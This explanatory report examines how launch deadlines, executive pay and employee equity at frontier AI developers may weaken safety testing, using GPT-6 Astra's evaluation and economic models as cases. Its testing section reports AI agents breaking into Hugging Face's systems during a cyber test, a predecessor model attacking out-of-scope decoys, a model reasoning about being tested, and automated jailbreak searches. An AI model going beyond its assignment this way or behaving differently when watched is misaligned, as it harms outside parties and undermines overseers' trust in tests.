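# Performance incentives, deadlines and pressure in AI developers and their effect on safety work

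## What safety teams do in an AI company and why they can delay a release

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They earn money from the models they release and compete to have the strongest one, so each has a reason to launch early. They also employ safety teams, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, build safeguards, and advise on whether the company may train a model further or release it. This work can delay a launch because tests take time and a bad result may require the company to change the model or its safeguards first. People disagree about whether launch dates, performance targets and pay in turn affect the safety work. Economists, psychologists, auditors and accident investigators have studied versions of this question in other kinds of organisation.

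### Basic terms

A target is a result that a company expects a person, a team or the whole firm to reach, usually by a deadline. An incentive is pay, equity (part-ownership of the company), promotion or standing that depends on results. Either can exist without the other. A team may work towards a launch date with no bonus for meeting it, and an employee with equity gains from a successful launch even if nobody set her a target.

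Other terms come from auditing. Internal control is the set of rules, processes and oversight that gives an organisation reasonable assurance that it meets its objectives. The assurance is only "reasonable" because no set of rules gives certainty. A control function is a unit that checks the work of others, such as risk, compliance or audit. A safety team is a control function if it has a say over release, but not if it only does safety research. An oversight body is the board, committee or public authority to which management answers for its controls. Internal-control standards also cover excessive pressure, which comes from goals or workload and can lead staff to cut corners.

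### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets risk thresholds for its models and the safeguards that each threshold triggers. Anthropic adopted its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version defined capability levels with required safeguards for each, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, which the company explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient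 safeguards during development, even if it has no plan to release the model.

Anthropic (2026) calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a "voluntary framework", and companies can change such policies. Anthropic replaced much of its own in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. OpenAI was rewriting its policy in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The law has also begun to require such documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Under this framework, OpenAI estimates the risk that remains once safeguards are in place and does not deploy a model if that risk exceeds an acceptable level. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed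 a threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, not on test scores alone.

### From training to launch: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and documented the safety work in detail, mainly in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the public safety report that accompanies a launch.

A model first learns from large datasets and then from reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards its better attempts at a task. Safety work starts during this training, which OpenAI used to teach Astra to refuse harmful requests and stay within the limits of its assignments. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and undergo a period of restricted use. OpenAI also encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored every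 run in which it used tools, and paused work that did not comply with the new rules. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as saying that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took. Safety work can therefore delay colleagues well before anyone sets a public launch date. OpenAI later described a general scheme in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), with one safety review before a model moves from sealed-off research to use by employees and another before its release to the public.

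The tests for dangerous abilities measure what someone could do with the model, or what it could do unprompted. OpenAI's preparedness team does this work. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), its head develops threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to serious harm), runs the tests, sets risk thresholds and determines when a model needs further safeguards. In one test, Astra had to answer 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. OpenAI had set the bar at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. With refusals counted as correct answers, the model cleared the bar on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

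Cybersecurity took more work. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Its experts also had Astra try to break into a widely used browser, and supervised without giving it ideas. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the real product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level.

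A model may have a dangerous ability but seldom use it, so OpenAI tests behaviour separately from ability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with a test that combined very hard tasks with decoy targets outside the assignment. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs when it worked without its usual safeguards, while Astra attacked them in none. OpenAI cautioned that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

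Testers also try to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Much of this work is searching for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's training to refuse. OpenAI automated a large part of the search by using other AI models as attackers. In one measured portion, running the model under attack took the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or a little over eight days on a thousand of them. The search found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private organisations also searched and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

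Outside testing gives the company a check on its own results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it tested Astra before launch. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, the security firm Irregular, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, also tested Astra before launch. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version, two of them with high-volume access. It often found Astra reasoning about being tested, and concluded that, given the limited time, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The Institute also reported limited testing time, and could not complete its tests of how well monitoring would catch Astra when the model acts through tools. Outside testers need a model close to its final form, so they have to start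 late, and they must finish before the launch date if their findings are to count in the release decision.

The findings determine which safeguards the company builds. For Astra, these included automatic classifiers that scan conversations and block dangerous answers, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task, bans on suspicious accounts, and a rule limiting the most powerful cybersecurity functions to vetted users. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI mentions the monitor's "significant compute cost". It also warned users that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

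Staff then write up the safeguards in an internal report for the release review, where the company weighs its safety findings before releasing a model. Astra passed this review, and OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept checking Astra after the launch, and on 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration.

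### What takes time, and who can say no

More computers speed up some of this work, such as multiple-choice tests and automated red-teaming, which a company can run in parallel. Better attack software also finds more weaknesses with the same computing power. Expert assessments are harder to speed up, and so are outside tests, which require staff at another organisation to learn an unfamiliar model. Laboratory studies with human participants can be slower still. OpenAI noted that further studies of this kind might change its biology rating, and launched with the stricter rating in place. A precautionary rating lets a company launch without waiting for proof, but requires stronger safeguards.

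A schedule can allow for all these steps, but a bad result is harder to plan for because someone then has to find the cause, build a protection and test again, and nobody knows beforehand how many rounds that will take. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. The announcement led the company to expand testing and slow development, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also committed to having government agencies and independent organisations evaluate the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote of delaying parts of development and release over "several weeks".

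A company's leadership normally has the power to stop a launch. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which dates from May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), oversees the decision. Before Astra launched, the group made a recommendation and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. A safety team can delay a release through its findings and advice, but the people who decide also run the business. Anthropic has given some powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management. Since April 2026, the Trust may request an outside review of the company's periodic risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's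 list of changes to the policy. A launch can go ahead without the Trust using these powers.

### Four routes from pressure to safety work

Pressure to launch could lead to shortened testing, in which safety testers get less time than they had for earlier models, or less than they say they need. This is the easiest effect to observe because there are records of start and end dates, but the dates need interpretation. Apollo had three days with Astra, but that doesn't show why it had only three. A team with better tools may also do in one week what used to take three.

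A company can also keep the schedule but give safety work fewer people or less computing power, so that the tests run for as long as before but cover less. Red-teaming on the scale of Astra's uses chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers, and when the company moves a specialist to a product team, the safety team loses her knowledge. Companies can also add resources. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was putting more computing power into understanding how its models reason and act, according to The Free Press Journal.

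Weaker findings are harder to detect. Even when testers have enough time and computing power, their conclusion can be milder than the evidence warrants because someone picked an easier test, raised a threshold or described a borderline result as a clear pass. This can happen without bad faith, since safety testing depends so much on judgement. OpenAI wrote that it was difficult to set a threshold for one new biology test of Astra. It settled on a preliminary figure using internal discussion, a statistical baseline and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra did not cross it. OpenAI was open about how it made this choice, but if a developer were less open, an outsider could not tell whether it had chosen a threshold out of caution or for convenience.

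Finally, leadership may overrule a finding and launch even though the safety team has clearly reported a serious problem. OpenAI's framework allows leadership to reject the advisory group's recommendation, and leadership may have good reasons to do so. This case needs a different remedy from the others, because another month of testing doesn't help when the company has already heard the team's advice and rejected it.

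### What each kind of evidence can show

Company documents set out who decides, which thresholds apply and sometimes how long a test ran. They are mainly evidence about time and the formal power to overrule. Companies write them about themselves, and readers can't tell from the text whether a finding was softened. Economic models derive what staff or rival firms would do from assumptions about what they want. These models can explain why effort would shift away from testing, or why competitors would all cut it at once, but they can't show that any company has done so.

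Experiments are the stronger evidence for claims about cause, because the researcher decides who gets a goal, a bonus or a tight deadline. They are especially useful for studying whether pressure weakens findings, since an experimenter who knows the true answer can count the misreports and the faults that people missed. However, the participants are rarely AI safety staff, and applying results from a laboratory task to a release review requires inference.

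Interviews and surveys can cover all four routes, but they record what people in the field believe, which may rest on hearsay. Staff accounts come from people closer to the events and may be the only public source on a finding that leadership overruled or a team that lost its computing power, but they usually give one side of a dispute. Releases that a company delayed or stopped are evidence that a safety finding can override a release date, but they don't show how often a concern failed to do so or how often nobody raised one.

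Official inquiries into accidents and misconduct in other industries can often compel documents and testimony, so they can trace pressure from a target set at the top to a check that someone skipped at the bottom. Because these inquiries start from failures, they leave out organisations that set equally hard targets and came to no harm. Internal-control standards set out what an organisation should do about excessive pressure, not what its staff actually do. One of the main standards was written for public bodies, so applying it to a private AI company requires a separate argument.

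## How AI companies set targets, pay and launch dates: the documentary record

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must send shareholders a proxy statement before each annual meeting, disclosing how they pay their top executives. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft all do this. A company that wants to list its shares gives similar details in a prospectus, filed on Form S-1. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. OpenAI has only submitted a confidential draft, so outsiders learn about pay there from leaks, press reports and the company's own announcements.

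The disclosure rules cover a few people at the top of each company. Their incentives matter because they can approve or stop a release, but the documents contain much less about everyone else.

### Executive pay

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, gets no annual bonus. In a March 2026 filing, Alphabet (2026) kept his salary at $2 million, unchanged since 2020, and gave him a new award of shares, as it does every three years. Some of the shares vest (become his property) over time, and others depend on performance. In April, Alphabet approved awards for four other executives, including performance units that vest only if the company does well over the long term. The charter of Alphabet's *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee* gives this board committee the job of setting performance measures, deciding bonus payouts and setting goals for senior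 management. Most of what Pichai gains or loses comes from the share price. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026) puts Pichai's 2025 pay at $10.9 million, of which $8.8 million went on personal security. On a measure that includes changes in the value of his unvested shares, he earned $213.9 million.

Meta pays a cash bonus to its top executives other than its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had raised the target for this bonus from 75% of salary to 200% to "motivate its executive officers to focus on company priorities". In 2026, Meta added large share awards that depend on the company's market value. *Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each if they hit goals* (Zillman, 2026) links these awards to a valuation of $9 trillion. Recipients of the awards include Andrew Bosworth and Chris Cox, the heads of technology and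 product (Chen, 2026, *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*).

In Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), some of Meta's shareholders asked the board to study whether executives' pay could depend partly on making the company's products safer for children. IPJC (2026), a Catholic social-justice group that published the proposal's text, argued that companies can also link pay to goals such as worker safety and customer satisfaction. The shareholders' request implies that child safety was not yet one of Meta's pay criteria.

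SpaceX paid Elon Musk $54,080 in 2025, according to Mint. The company has also promised him shares with extra voting rights if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. Neither condition concerns the safety of AI models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received about $18 million in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) breaks this down into $654,167 in salary, more than $13 million in shares and options, and about $4 million in other items, mainly security and a share buyback. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, received the same salary and equity. Their share awards vest every quarter as long as they stay, but only once the company's initial public offering (IPO) goes ahead. In 2026, the board promised both of them more shares, again tied partly to their staying and partly to the IPO. The press coverage does not report a bonus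 for launching a model or a condition about safety.

Anthropic writes safety into its legal structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elect a majority of the board and are "financially disinterested", so they do not gain when the share price rises. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concluded from the filing that the founders and employees, who have a large financial stake in the company, can together overrule the Trust.

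### Microsoft's security-linked pay

On 3 May 2024, Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, announced on the company's blog that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against its security plans. Chief executive Satya Nadella wrote to staff the same day, telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The pay change came after a 2023 breach in which hackers linked to China got into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for US officials. In spring 2024, a federal panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had called the company's security culture inadequate.

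Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2024 that, from July, security would decide one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus. The board's compensation committee would judge how well each executive had done, so hitting a numerical target would not be enough to earn the money.

Microsoft extended the idea to all employees that summer. In a memo that The Verge published in August 2024, Kathleen Hogan, then head of human resources, told staff that security would be a "Core Priority" for everyone. Employees would discuss with their managers what they had done for security, and managers would consider it when recommending rewards. This gives an engineer a reason to spend time on security even when her product has a deadline, although the effect depends on how much weight her manager gives to security work.

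The first visible effect on pay was a smaller cash bonus for Nadella. Microsoft reported in October 2024 that he had asked for the reduction because of his personal responsibility for security, and that he received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it was stock.

The new rules applied in full for the year to June 2025. Fintool's *Judson Althoff*, an investor-data summary of one senior executive's pay, gives a target cash bonus of $2.48 million. Half of it depended on revenue and operating income, and half on an assessment under three headings: security; product, customers and stakeholders; and culture. If security made up a third of that assessment, as Smith had promised, it accounted for about a sixth of the target bonus, or $414,000. Althoff scored 156.67% of target on the assessment as a whole.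 Nadella scored 151.67% and received a cash bonus of $9.56 million, according to AllMind AI, an automated financial news service.

Scores this far above target may mean that security improved a great deal, or that the directors scored generously. The combined figures don't show which, because they mix security with the other two headings. The sums are also small compared with the executives' stock. Security in this scheme means protecting Microsoft and its customers from attackers, which is different from testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Even so, Microsoft has shown that a large technology company can include a protective duty in both executive bonuses and ordinary staff reviews.

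Business Insider reported in November 2025 that from 2026 Meta would expect every employee's performance review to show "AI-driven impact", meaning results achieved with AI or work that helps to build AI. There is even less public evidence about promotions, and most of it comes from interviews with product managers and other staff.

### Equity ties everyone to the valuation

Most employees of frontier developers hold equity, usually as options or restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, so the holder gains the difference if the share price is higher. A restricted stock unit is a promise of one share, so it is worth the share price once it vests. The company fixes the number of options or units, and the exercise price of any options, when it makes the award. After that, the award's value depends on the share price.

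Dario Amodei's 2025 award shows how much an award can rise in value. In June 2025 he received 1,717,000 units, which Anthropic valued at $9.26 million. By the end of the year they were worth about $30.3 million. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share in November 2026. At that price, the same number of units would be worth about $142.5 million.

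Ordinary staff have gained too. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that holders of Anthropic's options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, with an average exercise price of $2.91. About $73 billion of that came from options they could already exercise. Both researchers and administrative staff received stock. The research firm Sacra estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested equity, but Reuters could not verify this, and Anthropic has not disclosed how the equity is distributed. The reported terms do not exclude safety staff, so a tester whose findings could delay a major model may own shares whose price depends partly on that model.

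It is hard to tell how much equity sways an employee's decisions. Most employees have almost no effect on the share price, so their equity gives them little reason to change what they do from day to day. Someone who takes part in a release review has more influence, and her equity gives her reasons both to avoid delay and to prevent accidents, since either may lower the share price. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". Equity therefore gives staff a reason to prevent harm that would hurt the company, but a weaker reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders or that would come to light only after they had sold their shares.

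While a company is private, staff can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. In 2025, Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. At its IPO, employees other than the founders could sell 10% on the first day and up to 35% more after the company's next results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees.

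These plans make it difficult for an employee who hears of a bad test result to sell her shares before the news becomes public, so she will probably still hold them when it does. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes further dates on which shares are released for sale, many of them soon after the company reports its financial results. Employees who want to sell on those dates have a particular interest in the share price, which a successful model launch could raise.

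Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to donate 80% of their shares, although each also intended to sell about $250 million worth at the IPO. Donating shares reduces what a founder personally gains from a high share price, but founders still have some interest in a high price because it makes their donations larger.

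Equity is also important at OpenAI, though the company has published few of its terms. Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned none. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. It also reported that OpenAI had stopped requiring new staff to stay six months before any equity vested, partly so that they would take risks without fearing dismissal before then. In June 2026, the company was planning to let employees sell shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

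### OpenAI's former exit terms

Until 2024, OpenAI could also use equity to keep former employees quiet. In May that year, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, which was unusual because vested equity is pay an employee has already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

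Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity, but said that it should never have been there and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Other papers showed that the company had pressed people to sign within days and had warned that those who didn't might be unable to take part in share sales. This was a serious threat because former employees of a private company had few other ways to sell their shares.

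Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. The terms could have discouraged safety staff from describing problems after they left, and may have made current staff more careful about speaking too, because they could expect to face the same terms. They are weaker evidence about testing, because such terms give nobody a reason to run fewer tests, though they make outsiders less likely to find out when someone does.

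Anthropic had used similar promises on a smaller scale. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had barred people from criticising it. He said Anthropic was removing the clause and that anyone who had signed it was free to speak.

### How companies choose launch dates

Developers seldom publish launch calendars or explain their choice of dates, so most of the evidence is about timing. Rivals' launches often fall close together. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened I/O, its annual conference for software developers. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, even though Dario Amodei had just called on the industry to slow down. Neither case proves that one company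 was reacting to the other, because the models must have been in preparation for some time. Zvi reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow its releases on its own, since it believes a slowdown works only if the whole industry joins.

A company conference creates a deadline. The date is public months ahead and the audience expects something new, so a team that misses it may have to launch without the publicity or wait for another occasion. Google regularly presents AI products at its I/O conference, but it can announce a model there and release it later, so the conference date doesn't always determine when safety testing ends.

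Anthropic's customers and fixed costs give it a standing reason to avoid long gaps between releases, even when no contract sets a delivery date. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and the company warned that many large clients had no long-term contract. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use the models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Mint's list of figures from the prospectus puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030. A customer without a long-term contract can leave as soon as a rival has a better model, but Anthropic must keep paying for its computers.

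Investors sometimes make large sums depend on a deadline. When SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, it disclosed that the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure itself by the end of the year. The condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, not the release of a model, but a company with that much money at stake has to devote attention to meeting the deadline.

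A company can also delay a financial event for safety reasons. In September 2026, Altman ruled out an OpenAI IPO that year, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* (2026) attributes the decision to the company's focus on safety concerns. OpenAI could wait partly because it could raise money without an IPO. It secured about $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic has told investors that new models could arrive so quickly that it might not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also named competitive pressure among the things that could draw it away from its mission, as Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports. These warnings show that Anthropic considers cutting its testing short a realistic possibility, but they don't prove that it has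 ever done so, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### The "code red" of December 2025

The best-documented case of a rival's launch changing a company's plans began in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* treats that release as the most significant moment in Google's effort to catch up with and pass OpenAI. On 1 December, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo, reported by The Information and The Wall Street Journal, that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He also encouraged people to move temporarily between teams and set up a daily call for those responsible for improving ChatGPT.

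OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. The Verge had reported a few days earlier that the company had moved the release forward from later in the month because of Gemini 3. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives overruled some employees who had asked for a later date so that they could improve the model. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, told reporters that the code red was not the reason for releasing the model that week, though it had helped by concentrating resources on ChatGPT. She said GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months.

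Both accounts could be largely true, since a company can work on a model for months and still bring its launch forward by a week or two. But the Journal's sources were anonymous, and they described a request for time to improve the model. The reports don't mention a request for more safety testing or how long the safety tests took. None of the work that Altman reportedly postponed was safety work. Staff may still have moved from other teams to work on ChatGPT, but the reports don't indicate whether any came from safety teams.

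The case is fairly good evidence that a competitor can change OpenAI's priorities within two weeks and that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes refuse staff who ask for more time, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety testing. Establishing that would require the original test schedule, the dates testers received the model, and what the testers asked for.

### What the companies do not disclose

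The largest gap in the public record concerns how companies evaluate and reward safety staff. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of its preparedness team at $555,000 a year plus equity, but it has not published how it would rate that person's performance or whether a finding that delayed a launch would count in their favour. For testers below that level, the public record doesn't show whether their managers are also responsible for shipping products, whether the company rewards testers for meeting a release date, or what happens to the career of someone who recommends a delay that later turns out to have been unnecessary. To limit similar conflicts of interest, bank regulators restrict how banks pay control staff.

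Companies also keep most of their targets private. Meta tells shareholders that it wants executives to focus on "company priorities", which may or may not include safety. An executive might have a safety goal or a launch goal that never appears in a filing. OpenAI's prospectus will remain confidential until shortly before an IPO, and even once public, it need not explain how the company rates its testers.

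Launch schedules are just as hard to examine from outside. A system card may give the number of days an outside tester had, as OpenAI's did for Astra, but it omits the launch date management first wanted and the amount of time the tester requested. Customer contracts could contain delivery dates or promises about new models, but companies generally keep these terms secret.

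## Economic models of pay, deadlines and competition

Frontier developers publish little about how they reward safety staff, so outsiders often have to infer the effects of bonuses and deadlines from general principles. Economists have modelled an employee with two duties, software developers with deadlines they cannot meet, and rival teams racing to build a powerful AI. The results depend heavily on a few facts about the company, such as whether it can measure safety work and what happens to someone who asks for more time.

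### The multitask problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. The multitask problem is that workers put less effort into one duty when another is easier to measure and reward.

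Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer divides her effort between shipping, e1, and safety, e2. The company rewards the two at rates a1 and a2. Her effort has a personal cost, in tiredness and lost time, of

½(e1² + e2² + 2g·e1·e2).

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort costs her more than the last. The number g measures how far the two duties compete for her attention. If g is positive, work on one makes further work on the other more costly. A little more shipping effort costs her e1 + g·e2 per unit, and a little more safety effort costs e2 + g·e1. She does best when these costs equal the rewards a1 and a2, which gives

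e2 = (a2 − g·a1)/(1 − g²).

The formula for e1 is the same with a1 and a2 exchanged.

Let g be 0.5 and a2, the reward for safety, be 0.8. When a1, the reward for shipping, is 1.0, she puts 0.80 into shipping and 0.40 into safety. If the company raises a1 to 1.4, her shipping effort rises to 1.33 and her safety effort falls to 0.13, though a2 has not changed. Her total effort has gone up, so a manager who looks at output would probably think the bonus was working. At a1 = 1.6, she stops doing safety work.

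The company could bring safety effort back to 0.40 by raising a2 from 0.8 to 1.0, but only if it can measure safety work well enough to reward it. Safety work is hard to measure because a tester who finds no problem may have examined a safe model thoroughly or a dangerous one carelessly. A bonus for the number of tests would encourage testers to run easy ones.

If the company cannot measure safety effort at all, it can still protect it by paying less for shipping. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived the best rate for the measurable duty in this situation. With the cost function above, it is

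a1 = (B1 − g·B2)/(1 + r·σ²·(1 − g²)).

B1 and B2 are the values to the company of one more unit of shipping effort and safety effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in her measured results. The denominator reflects an older argument for weak bonuses, that people dislike having their pay depend on luck. The numerator reflects the multitask argument. Each unit of shipping effort that the bonus buys costs the company g units of safety effort, so the company should subtract the value of that loss. If both kinds of effort are worth 1, g is 0.5 and luck plays no part, the best rate is 0.5. If safety effort is worth twice as much as shipping effort, the best rate is zero, even though the company can measure shipping perfectly.

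Holmstrom and Milgrom used a more extreme version to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. They assumed that the builder had two duties, finishing on time and something the homeowner couldn't measure, such as attention to detail. An hour on either was equally tiring, and the job was worthless if the builder neglected the second. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder would put all their effort into finishing on time, so a fixed price was best. Punctuality bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the buyer can specify quality standards and check them. By the same reasoning, a bonus for meeting a launch date does less damage if someone else can check the safety work.

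A fixed wage only works if people make some effort without a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that they do. The example can include professional commitment if the engineer gets no pay for safety work but cares about it as much as she would about a reward of 0.8. She then makes the same choices as before, and her safety effort still falls from 0.40 to 0.13 when the shipping bonus rises. Stronger commitment would raise both figures but not change the size of the drop. The model does not describe someone who refuses to skip a test whatever the company pays her.

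Shipping work may also make safety work easier, because an engineer who builds a product learns where it fails. In that case g is negative, and a larger shipping bonus increases her safety effort. Unlike a launch bonus, equity can reward both duties. If equity raised a1 and a2 by 0.4 each, safety effort in the example would rise from 0.40 to 0.67. With g at 0.5, safety effort falls only if equity raises the reward for safety by less than half as much as it raises the reward for shipping. The effect of equity therefore depends on how strongly the share price responds to safety.

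Separating the duties is a more direct remedy. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak bonuses, and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong ones. This supports having a safety team that earns nothing extra for shipping. But they warned that an employer can't always split the work, because someone who produces output can often work faster by taking less care. A separate team can test a finished AI model, but the engineers who train it still make choices that affect its safety. The economic model also doesn't include a release review, where executives with large equity stakes can overrule a tester whose own pay doesn't depend on the release.

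Rules can also partly replace rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. A rule that no model may launch until staff have completed certain tests would reduce what an engineer gains by skipping them, though it couldn't ensure that staff did them carefully.

### Deadlines and hidden shortcuts

Even without a bonus at stake, staff may cut corners if they fear the consequences of being late. Austin's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) models developers who care about quality but worry that a missed deadline will hurt their careers. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts one of his examples, of a team that fell behind while writing software for a new manufacturing plant. The team met its deadline by taking a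 shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who report to the same manager. Each has a probability p of getting a deadline that she cannot meet with good work, and each knows her own deadline but not her colleague's. If her deadline is realistic, she does good work. If it is unrealistic, she can admit that she will be late or take a shortcut that the manager will not notice.

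In Austin's model, a developer who admits a delay suffers a career penalty, C, unless her colleague also admits one, in which case neither looks bad. Shortcuts harm the company's image, which lowers each developer's payoff by Q1 if one of them takes a shortcut and by Q2 if both do. Austin assumed that C is larger than Q2, and Q2 larger than Q1.

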